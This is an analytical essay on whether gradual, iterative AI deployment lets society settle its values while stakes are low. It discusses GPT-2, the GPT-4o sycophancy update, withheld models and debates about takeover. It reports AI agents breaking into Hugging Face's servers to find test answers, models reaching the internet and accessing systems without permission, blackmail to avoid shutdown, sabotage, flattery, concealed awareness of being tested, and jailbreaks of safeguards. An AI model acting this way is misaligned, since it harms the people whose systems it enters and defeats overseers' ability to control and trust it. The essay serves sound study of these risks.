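# Can a gradual transition to advanced AI let society decide what it wants while the stakes are low?

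## What the claim says and what it assumes

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) is better than a sudden one. OpenAI defined AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulation. It would also let society and AI "co-evolve", and let people "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". To make the transition gradual, OpenAI releases a series of increasingly powerful models to the public and learns from each before releasing the next, a practice it calls iterative deployment.

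Altman argues for a gradual transition because the course of AI is hard to predict. Society will have to decide what AI systems may do, how to deal with bias in them and how to handle lost jobs, and the best decisions depend on the path the technology takes. Altman wrote that most expert predictions had so far been wrong, which makes planning in a vacuum very difficult. In a footnote, he gave OpenAI's own record as an example. Its founders had not expected the scale of models to matter as much as it did, and they had at first thought they should release everything, a view they later gave up. Altman therefore favored releasing weaker versions of the technology and correcting course, to avoid situations in which people have only one chance to get it right.

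### The four links

The argument is that released AI systems give people experience, that this experience leads them to agree on what they want, and that their agreement becomes rules before the stakes rise.

For example, a company releases a chatbot that writes passable school essays. Within a term, teachers have marked essays that no pupil wrote, and parents have seen the chatbot help a child finally understand fractions. Parents and teachers argue, and most come to agree that a chatbot may explain and quiz but may not write work that counts toward a grade. School boards add this to their exam rules, and the company adds a setting that gives pupils hints instead of answers. Meanwhile, the worst consequence of a mistake is a year of undeserved grades, which schools can correct by retesting pupils without computers.

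The story could go differently at every step. The damage might be something nobody notices in a classroom. Parents might remain divided. The board might need three years, by which time pupils would be using something quite different. A whole cohort might leave school unable to write, which retaking an exam would not fix.

OpenAI was vaguest about the middle of the chain. In the 2023 essay, Altman hoped that "the institutions of the world" would agree on extremely wide bounds for the use of AI, within which each user would have a lot of discretion, and he promised experiments in gathering outside input. Three months later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two other founders wrote that people around the world should set these bounds democratically. The founders added that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

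The preference for small steps is much older than AI. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering" over attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. His reformer changes one institution at a time, compares the result with what he expected and corrects it, because after changing everything at once he could not tell which change did the damage. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that governments mostly make small changes to existing policy, and are right to. He observed that people often discover what they value by choosing between concrete measures, and that they can agree on a measure while disagreeing about the values behind it. Both men were writing about governments that choose the size of their own steps, whereas in AI a handful of companies choose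 the steps and the public responds.

### The reservations in the 2023 essay

Altman hedged the argument himself. He wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly fast, and that even a transition that starts slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages". If so, the transition would be fastest near the end, when mistakes would do the most harm.

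He also wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models could shift, for instance if releases empowered malicious users or accelerated an unsafe race, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. He gave no test for when the balance had shifted. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander likened the promise to an oil company's pledge to take climate change seriously later.

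The most important reservation is that releasing models in small steps might not by itself give society enough time, and the rest of the argument depends on that time. Altman thought that AGI developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. He thought this might be necessary "to give society enough time to adapt", even if the technical safety problems did not require it.

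### Three things that can be slow

"Gradual" can describe how quickly AI's capabilities grow, how quickly companies release them, or how quickly they spread into everyday use by people, firms and institutions (diffusion). One of these can be fast while another is slow.

AI companies can have more capable models than the ones they have released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited use inside OpenAI exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed, and the company paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. OpenAI was learning carefully and by iteration, but the people who gained the experience were its own staff. The wider the gap between the models a company uses itself and those the public can use, the more the public bases its views on systems the company has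 already surpassed.

Diffusion can in turn lag behind release. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". Simple uses still spread quickly. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day. A society can therefore have a lot of experience with AI but very little with its strongest abilities. Slow diffusion gives society more time to respond to harms that grow with use, such as lost jobs or pupils who never learn to write, but not to dangers that need only one determined user or one model inside one laboratory.

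A gradual transition can also begin early. In another footnote to the 2023 essay, Altman distinguished when AGI arrives from the speed of takeoff, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligence (AI far better than the best human experts in practically every field). He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. An early start might make coordination easier, and it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump. On this view, fast progress now leads to slow progress later, which is close to the opposite of what most readers would take "gradual" to mean.

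Daily life is a poor guide to any of this. In July 2026 Sam Altman said on a podcast that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans and change accelerates, had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes his view that the transformation begins while people remain in control and life still seems normal. If he is right, people could pass the moment for decision without noticing anything unusual.

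### What "stakes" and "settling values" mean

The stakes of a mistake with AI depend on how much harm it could do and how hard it would be to undo. If a popular chatbot fails for a day, it disrupts the work of millions of people, but the trouble is over by the next morning. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may do no immediate harm, but nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI's March 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* places possible failures on a scale that combines both factors, from harm to a single person, through painful setbacks for humanity, to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

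The size of a harm depends on the number of users as well as the power of the model. Altman wrote in June 2025 that a small misalignment can do a great deal of damage when hundreds of millions of people use the system. The stakes can therefore rise even while each conversation stays harmless. But for a society that learns by trial, whether a harm can be reversed matters more than its size. People can learn from a large mistake if they can repair it, but what they learn from an irreversible one can only help in later cases.

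The argument thus relies on a period when AI is capable enough for people to learn useful lessons from it and they can still correct their mistakes. People learn little about a strong system from a very weak one, so this period starts only once AI is capable enough to be instructive. If AI reaches that level only at about the time it becomes dangerous, the period may be short or may never occur.

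Settling values inside that window only requires enough agreement on what AI may do, and for whom, to write it into rules. Parents who disagree about the purpose of schooling can still agree that a chatbot should not take a student's exam. Not everyone has to favor a rule, provided the losing side accepts it. The rules should also remain open to revision. In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI wanted society's broad bounds to "evolve with human values and contexts", and a settlement that nobody could revise would be a case of lock-in, in which some values, rules or holders of power become very hard to change. Agreement on a rule also doesn't solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to obey it.

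Altman has at times asked for much more. *The Gentle Singularity* defines the alignment problem as getting AI systems to act toward "what we collectively really want over the long-term". It gives social media feeds as an example of misalignment, since they satisfy the wish to keep scrolling but override what people want on reflection. Society could set wide bounds with freedom inside them and still be far from meeting this demand, because someone would also have to work out what people want on reflection and how to combine the wishes of people who want different things.

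### How OpenAI restated the claim

The first restatements were more confident than the original. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman described launching products "early and often" as a way to give society and the technology time to co-evolve, and he expected life to go on mostly the same in the short run. OpenAI set out a theory behind the practice in a March 2025 statement. The company said it had once pictured AGI as a single moment, and had therefore treated weak systems with outsized caution, as rehearsals. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

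OpenAI's example of its old caution was GPT-2, a language model whose full version it at first withheld in 2019. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputed this history, arguing that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought the new statement pushed the company toward releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Altman later came close to agreeing with him about the history. In *Our principles* (2026), he called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. The dispute matters because taking small steps can mean either holding back the strongest version while watching what people do with a weaker one, or releasing the strongest version and watching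 what happens.

In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, called OpenAI's messaging about the expected pace of progress confusing and asked what "continuous" was supposed to mean. This is a good question, since a curve can be smooth and very steep. In his June 2025 essay, Altman wrote that the "takeoff has started" and also that progress was "one smooth curve". He urged the world to start a conversation about the broad bounds on AI as soon as possible, which suggests that it had not yet begun, more than two years after the essay that relied on it.

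OpenAI made a larger concession in November 2025, when it described two schools of thought. On the first, AI is a "normal technology", people have time to adapt, and the usual tools of public policy should work. On the second, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything humanity has seen. OpenAI reasoned that typical regulation should not be expected to do much in that case, and that it would probably have to work with the executive branches of several countries instead. Relying on public experience to produce ordinary rules therefore fits only the first view, and OpenAI did not say which it expected to prove right. It also raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces the next, more capable AI.

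By 2026 slowing down had become central to the argument. In April Altman repeated that society and technology co-evolve, "and that requires time", and said he expected periods in which developers and governments would have to solve serious problems before going further. In June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that within a few years AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. They wanted an international organization that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety and society's resilience could keep up. Pachocki later wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". A week after that, in September, Altman endorsed "pacing", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support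 for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

OpenAI had raised the possibility of a slowdown before. Besides the reservation in the first essay, it had suggested in May 2023 that developers might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier. In 2023, however, gradual release was meant to provide the time, with a slowdown in reserve for critical moments. Three years later, OpenAI's leaders were asking companies and governments to create that time by agreement. None of the company's or Altman's statements quoted here from February 2025 to June 2026 repeats the assurance about low stakes, although OpenAI came near it in November 2025 when it asked for minimal extra regulation of systems at about the level of capability available then. Altman still spoke of co-evolution in an August 2026 interview, saying "Society and the model will evolve together", according to SiliconANGLE's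 *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added, in a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. Passing each new capability threshold would require showing that the safeguards are sufficient. The education researcher Stephen Downes, in a commentary on the post (2026), called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He would be right if developers judged their own safeguards, but much less so if the judge were someone who could refuse to let them proceed.

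## What society learns from released AI systems, and what it does not see

Altman's argument begins with what people learn from released AI systems. A problem appears in wide use, someone notices it and traces it to the model, and the developer or the public responds. Any of these steps can fail, and for some kinds of harm they all fail.

### How release produces knowledge

Wide use finds faults that testing misses, largely because of its scale. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million, a company that checks 10,000 conversations before release has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault at all. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, the fault will occur about a hundred times a day. Users also make requests that no tester thought of. But wide use does not help much in finding faults that ordinary requests never trigger.

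Someone must then notice the problem and see that the model caused it. This is easy if a chatbot invents a train connection and leaves a traveler stranded. It is much harder if the harm is slow. A pupil who relies on a chatbot for five years may end up writing badly, but nobody knows how well that pupil would have written without it, and schools will have changed in other ways in the meantime. If a chatbot nudged millions of people slightly toward one political opinion, each conversation could look harmless. Finding the pattern would require comparing a great many conversations, which usually only the company that runs the model can do. Other harms are hard to trace because people conceal them. The victim of a fraudulent email cannot tell which model wrote it, and the sender has no reason to disclose it.

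Even experts with detailed records can fail to identify the AI model behind an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught a system of AI agents breaking into its servers. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company found out only when OpenAI recognized the models as its own.

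The response to a fault depends on who is able and willing to act. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it within a day, but it may not want to, particularly if users enjoy the fault.

### GPT-2

OpenAI tried to organize this kind of learning in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in four stages. It published the smallest version in February and larger ones in May, August and November, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The versions ranged from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explained that staging left time between releases to analyze risks and benefits. The company wanted to use findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones, according to a passage that VentureBeat quoted. In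 August OpenAI still allowed that malicious use of the third version, or a research partner's findings, might change its plan to release the fourth.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. This was weak evidence of safety, because a spammer who used GPT-2 well would have left little trace. GPT-2 may also have written too poorly to be worth misusing. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely once such systems wrote more reliably and coherently, so it could learn little from nine months with GPT-2 about how people would use a better model. It did learn that text from larger models was harder to recognize as machine-written, and that training detectors on this text made them more accurate.

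Staging GPT-2's release also gained only as much time as other researchers needed to catch up. CSET describes several who replicated the model in whole or in part during 2019, one of whom announced he would publish his copy.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise mainly as practice. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was producing one. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had staged the release of a language model, applauded the intent but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted. Both had a point, since the danger was small but the procedure was sensible. The public also knew that a stronger version existed, roughly how strong it was and when OpenAI planned to release it, which was often not the case with later releases.

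### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of the whole process working is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them.

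OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the fault to the model's training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor answers that agree with them, so this signal rewarded agreement. The update also included several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

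OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. The company gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

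The correction took about five days from the start of the rollout. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 more hours. It then promised to block launches over behavior problems even when the measurements looked good, test for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, and planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch.

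OpenAI also learned that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. It wrote that this had become clear "as AI and society have co-evolved", and that it would now treat such advice as part of its safety work. Testing the model could not have revealed this, because the finding was about what people had come to want from ChatGPT.

The case supports Altman's argument, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. The change was sudden, so users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. They could see the fault in their own conversations and post it online. Willison (2025), a software developer, reported that several journalists contacted him about the story within days. Only one company had to act, and it still had the old version. If the flattery had increased gradually over a year of small updates,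 users would have had nothing to compare it with, and the trial before launch suggests that many would have been content.

OpenAI also decided on its own how much its model could agree with users. Its users would not all have set the same limit, as the company discovered when it later withdrew GPT-4o altogether and brought it back after protests.

### The internal-public gap

Users can find problems only in models they can use. The gap between released models and a company's internal models became a matter of public dispute in 2026 because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

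Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos would be very capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely, the first time it had done this for any model. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Instead, it gave access to a limited set of partners through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Claude Fable 5, the first model of the same class for the general public, came out on June 9, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos.

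The public had had Fable 5 for three days when, on June 12, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to it and to a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also reached the public late. According to Quartz (2026), the Trump administration wanted federal agencies to evaluate the model first and asked OpenAI to release it in stages, and general release began on July 9.

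A company can share what it learns from a model without releasing the model. In April, Anthropic published a long assessment of Mythos Preview, the first it had published for a model it was not making generally available. The company reported rare cases in which its models had taken clearly disallowed actions. It also described oversights, discovered late, that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. This information was valuable, and some of it was unflattering, but outsiders could learn only what Anthropic had looked for and decided to publish. Most of them could not test the model themselves to look for anything else.

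### Reasons to hold a model back

Anthropic held Mythos back mainly to prevent misuse. It wrote on May 22 in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to keep such models from potentially causing severe harm. Anyone with access to such a model without safeguards could find and exploit software flaws much more cheaply.

The delay also gave defenders time. In the first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Repairs elsewhere were slower. Maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old,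 but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A head start therefore helps less than the number of discovered flaws suggests, because attackers can still use unrepaired flaws.

By June 9 Anthropic considered its safeguards good enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. People seeking rewards for getting past the safeguards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works against the safeguards in general, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress toward one.

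The government's order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests.

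Here a weakness came to light quickly and the government responded at once, but there was no agreed way to judge how serious the weakness was. Anthropic and other companies then began to draft one. Their proposal scores a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily someone can discover it. Experience with a released model thus led to a draft standard within three weeks, but the companies drafting it had a direct interest in the result, and the public had no evident part in it.

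### The Hugging Face incident

A model can affect the public without being released to it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate them from the internet, but the agents reached it and, without being asked, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI (2026) described the main model involved as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The public therefore had no experience of this model that could have given warning of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, had gone on general release two days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI ran it in the test with weaker safeguards than the customers' version had.

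According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team at the company noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant these warning signs were, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company disclosed its part two days later.

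OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and in August it published a full technical report. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behavior. Anthropic later raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in its own models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The industry thus learned a good deal from a model that nobody outside OpenAI had used. But the victim was the first to disclose the incident publicly. The agents also broke into systems on OpenAI's own network, and if they had stayed there, the public would have depended on OpenAI to report it.

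Four months later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen in all, described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

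An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check what they said about the tests. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that the gap was large. The public sees some of what the hidden models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check such a proof, but they cannot learn from it how the model behaves when it has access to a company's servers.

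### Whether delay leaves society less prepared

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, thinks well-meant delays to public release may be doing harm. In *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), he recommends that companies delay release only if they also slow development and internal use.

Lifland mainly worries about an AI takeover, either by an AI with its own goals or on behalf of a small group of people. He imagines a company that uses one model internally to build a more capable successor. The successor might do damage only after its public release, but its goals would depend on the model that built it. Testing the successor just before release could be too late, because it might be able to appear safe, and competitors and customers would be pressing for access. Lifland thinks people can still intervene earlier, when the company starts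 using a model for its own AI research.

Delay at the later point also has drawbacks. The public and its representatives fall behind in understanding what AI can do, and fewer people share in its power. Outside researchers also have to do safety work on weaker models. Lifland grants that giving access to selected researchers, officials and businesses would preserve some of the benefits of release, but he expects most of them to be lost.

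The events of 2026 partly support this. The Hugging Face incident showed that internal use can harm outsiders, and Willison (2026) called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts efforts to secure software. But restricted access to Mythos was enough to start a large repair effort. It also engaged the US government, which worked closely with Anthropic while preparing an executive order on AI and security. The government issued the order on June 2, a week before the public could use any model of this class. Officials and security firms can evidently learn a lot from limited access, but Altman's argument also needs parents, teachers and voters to form a view, and they can't learn much this way.

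Lifland takes the risk of misuse seriously and thinks delaying public release probably reduces it in the near term. Over perhaps one to five years he finds the effect unclear, since public use reveals risks and lets more defenders prepare. He expects delay to be harmful in the long run, because how well society has handled AI as a whole will matter most then. He also considers deliberately keeping public models well behind the best ones, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. This might work, but it would be expensive and take discipline, and society would be unprepared for a sudden jump in what the public could use. The effect of delay also depends on the type of misuse. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse to help with biological weapons without hindering defenders much.

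He thinks the biggest drawback of release is plausibly that it helps rivals. Other developers can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its answers, which speeds up the whole field and narrows the leader's advantage. He guesses that the benefits still outweigh this drawback and that safeguards could block some of the help. He also concedes that delaying public release might be a step toward delaying internal use, in which case it could be worth the downsides.

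That last concession matters because the public falls further behind with every week of delay if a company holds back a model but keeps using it to build the next one. If the company stops using the model too, the public loses much less by waiting. Lifland thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it because he judged the risk that it would cause a global catastrophe to be low. Someone more worried about thousands of unpatched flaws than about a catastrophe could accept his reasoning and still have waited until June.

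### "Too dangerous for the public"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a rule based on a similar concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, published on December 2, 2026, Patel (2026) added the condition that the model must first have been available to the public for at least 90 days.

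Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to build its successor. If a company's monitoring cannot catch the model helping a user make a weapon, he reasons, it cannot catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data. Corrupted training data would be worse, because the next model would be more capable. He would allow companies time to build safeguards before release, and they could train the public version to refuse advanced AI research so that foreign competitors could not use it for that.

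He also expects the gap between companies' internal models and their public ones to grow unless something prevents it. As progress speeds up, a three-month delay means a larger difference in capability. Preparing a public release takes work that doesn't help the company's own research, and each release that threatens jobs could bring a political reaction. Income from customers also matters less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness, which estimated that Anthropic accounted for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year.

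His inference from public danger to internal danger is strongest when the danger comes from the model's own conduct. If a model deceives its monitors or escapes from its test environment, it makes little sense to let it build the next one. Mills's sources describe behavior of this kind. The inference is weaker when the danger comes from users. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure, but held it back because outsiders might use it to attack software. A company's employees may be able to use such a model safely for work unrelated to attacks. Patel's comparison of monitoring tasks makes the two cases more alike, but spotting a malicious request is still a different problem from spotting sabotage by the model.

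Ninety days of public use may also not prove much. The blogger AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found most of the essay persuasive, but was less convinced that a public period without trouble would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for building its successor. Users recognized the GPT-4o update as faulty within a weekend, but a decline in pupils' writing would take far longer than 90 days to detect. And if the public version refused to do advanced AI research, as Patel suggests it might, nobody outside the company would see during the waiting period how the model behaves when doing that research, which is the task the period is meant to make safe.

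## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

A period of low stakes helps society only if what people learn in it still holds when the stakes are high. Some lessons are technical, about how to make AI systems behave as intended, and these can fail because a stronger system works differently. Others are about values, meaning what people want from AI. These can be right for a weak system but of little use later, because people will face questions about a stronger system that didn't come up with the weaker one.

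### The case for continuity

Developers build each new model much like the last, and it is usually only somewhat more capable. A fault that would be disastrous in a very strong model should therefore appear first in weaker models, in a milder form that people can study and correct. A reader of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected several statements of this view. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, "giving us some chances to iterate". Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected people to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error.

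The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They do it by practicing in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

Events in 2026 partly support this. During security tests that summer, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in reports on earlier models. It therefore knew about them before the incidents, as the continuity argument predicts, but had not managed to remove them.

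### The single attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that continuity fails at the most important point, when AI becomes able to kill everyone. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that developers can safely test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it. They argue that if the methods fail then, nobody will be left to learn from the failure.

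A weak AI can't overpower its makers, so its good behavior doesn't show what it would do if it could. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing a future dictator by putting him in mock charge of a town. He may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up. Researchers could try to fool an AI into thinking it has a chance to take over, but an AI they can fool is weaker than the one they are worried about. They could also study its internal workings to predict what it would do, but the prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they grow stronger, which nobody could have tested on an AI able to take over. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions for centuries but fails near the speed of light. The only early hints of its limits were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

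In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky adds the case of NASA's Mars Observer. Its engineers had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but they lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapor had leaked into the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced. Yudkowsky grants that earlier missions had taught NASA a great deal, but argues that it wasn't enough. He also wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he did not claim any of the difficulties of alignment would be impossible to overcome in a hundred years.

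Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Marks accepted that there will be critical attempts and that each level of capability brings some risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe. But he thought work on weaker systems could substantially change this risk. How much it helps would depend on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. He said Yudkowsky's essay had not changed his mind because it did not settle how useful such work is.

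Marks is right that the number of attempts doesn't determine how much people can learn beforehand. But a small increase in capability may greatly increase what an AI can get away with. An AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because a stronger rival could soon replace it, and people could learn from the failed attempt. As *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out, an AI that is about 95% likely to succeed would still be in a significantly new situation.

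In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith accepts this problem, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes", and breaks a possible answer into four steps. First, developers would make an AI follow instructions in situations where it could not succeed in going rogue. Second, they would make sure that it isn't faking its good behavior there. Third, they would study how its behavior carries over between safe situations until they could predict what it will do in dangerous ones. Fourth, they would give it instructions that rule out going rogue. The third step resembles ordinary science if the AI isn't hiding anything, but if it is, the tests are misleading. Carlsmith expects the first three steps to need significant scientific progress, and he isn't sure that the four steps together deserve to be called a plan.

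Even current models complicate the second step. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated models' internal activity into readable text. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its answers. Like the mock dictator, a model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being tested. However, the researchers did detect this unmentioned recognition, and Carlsmith's approach depends on tools that can do so.

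### Whether good behavior carries over

Anthropic's training experiments show how a safety method that worked for chatbots can be inadequate for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In 2025 the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For instance, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models behaved this way. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, which had been enough while people mostly chatted with models but did not prepare them to work as agents.

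The researchers then tried different kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when tempted to. At first, it did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and roughly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

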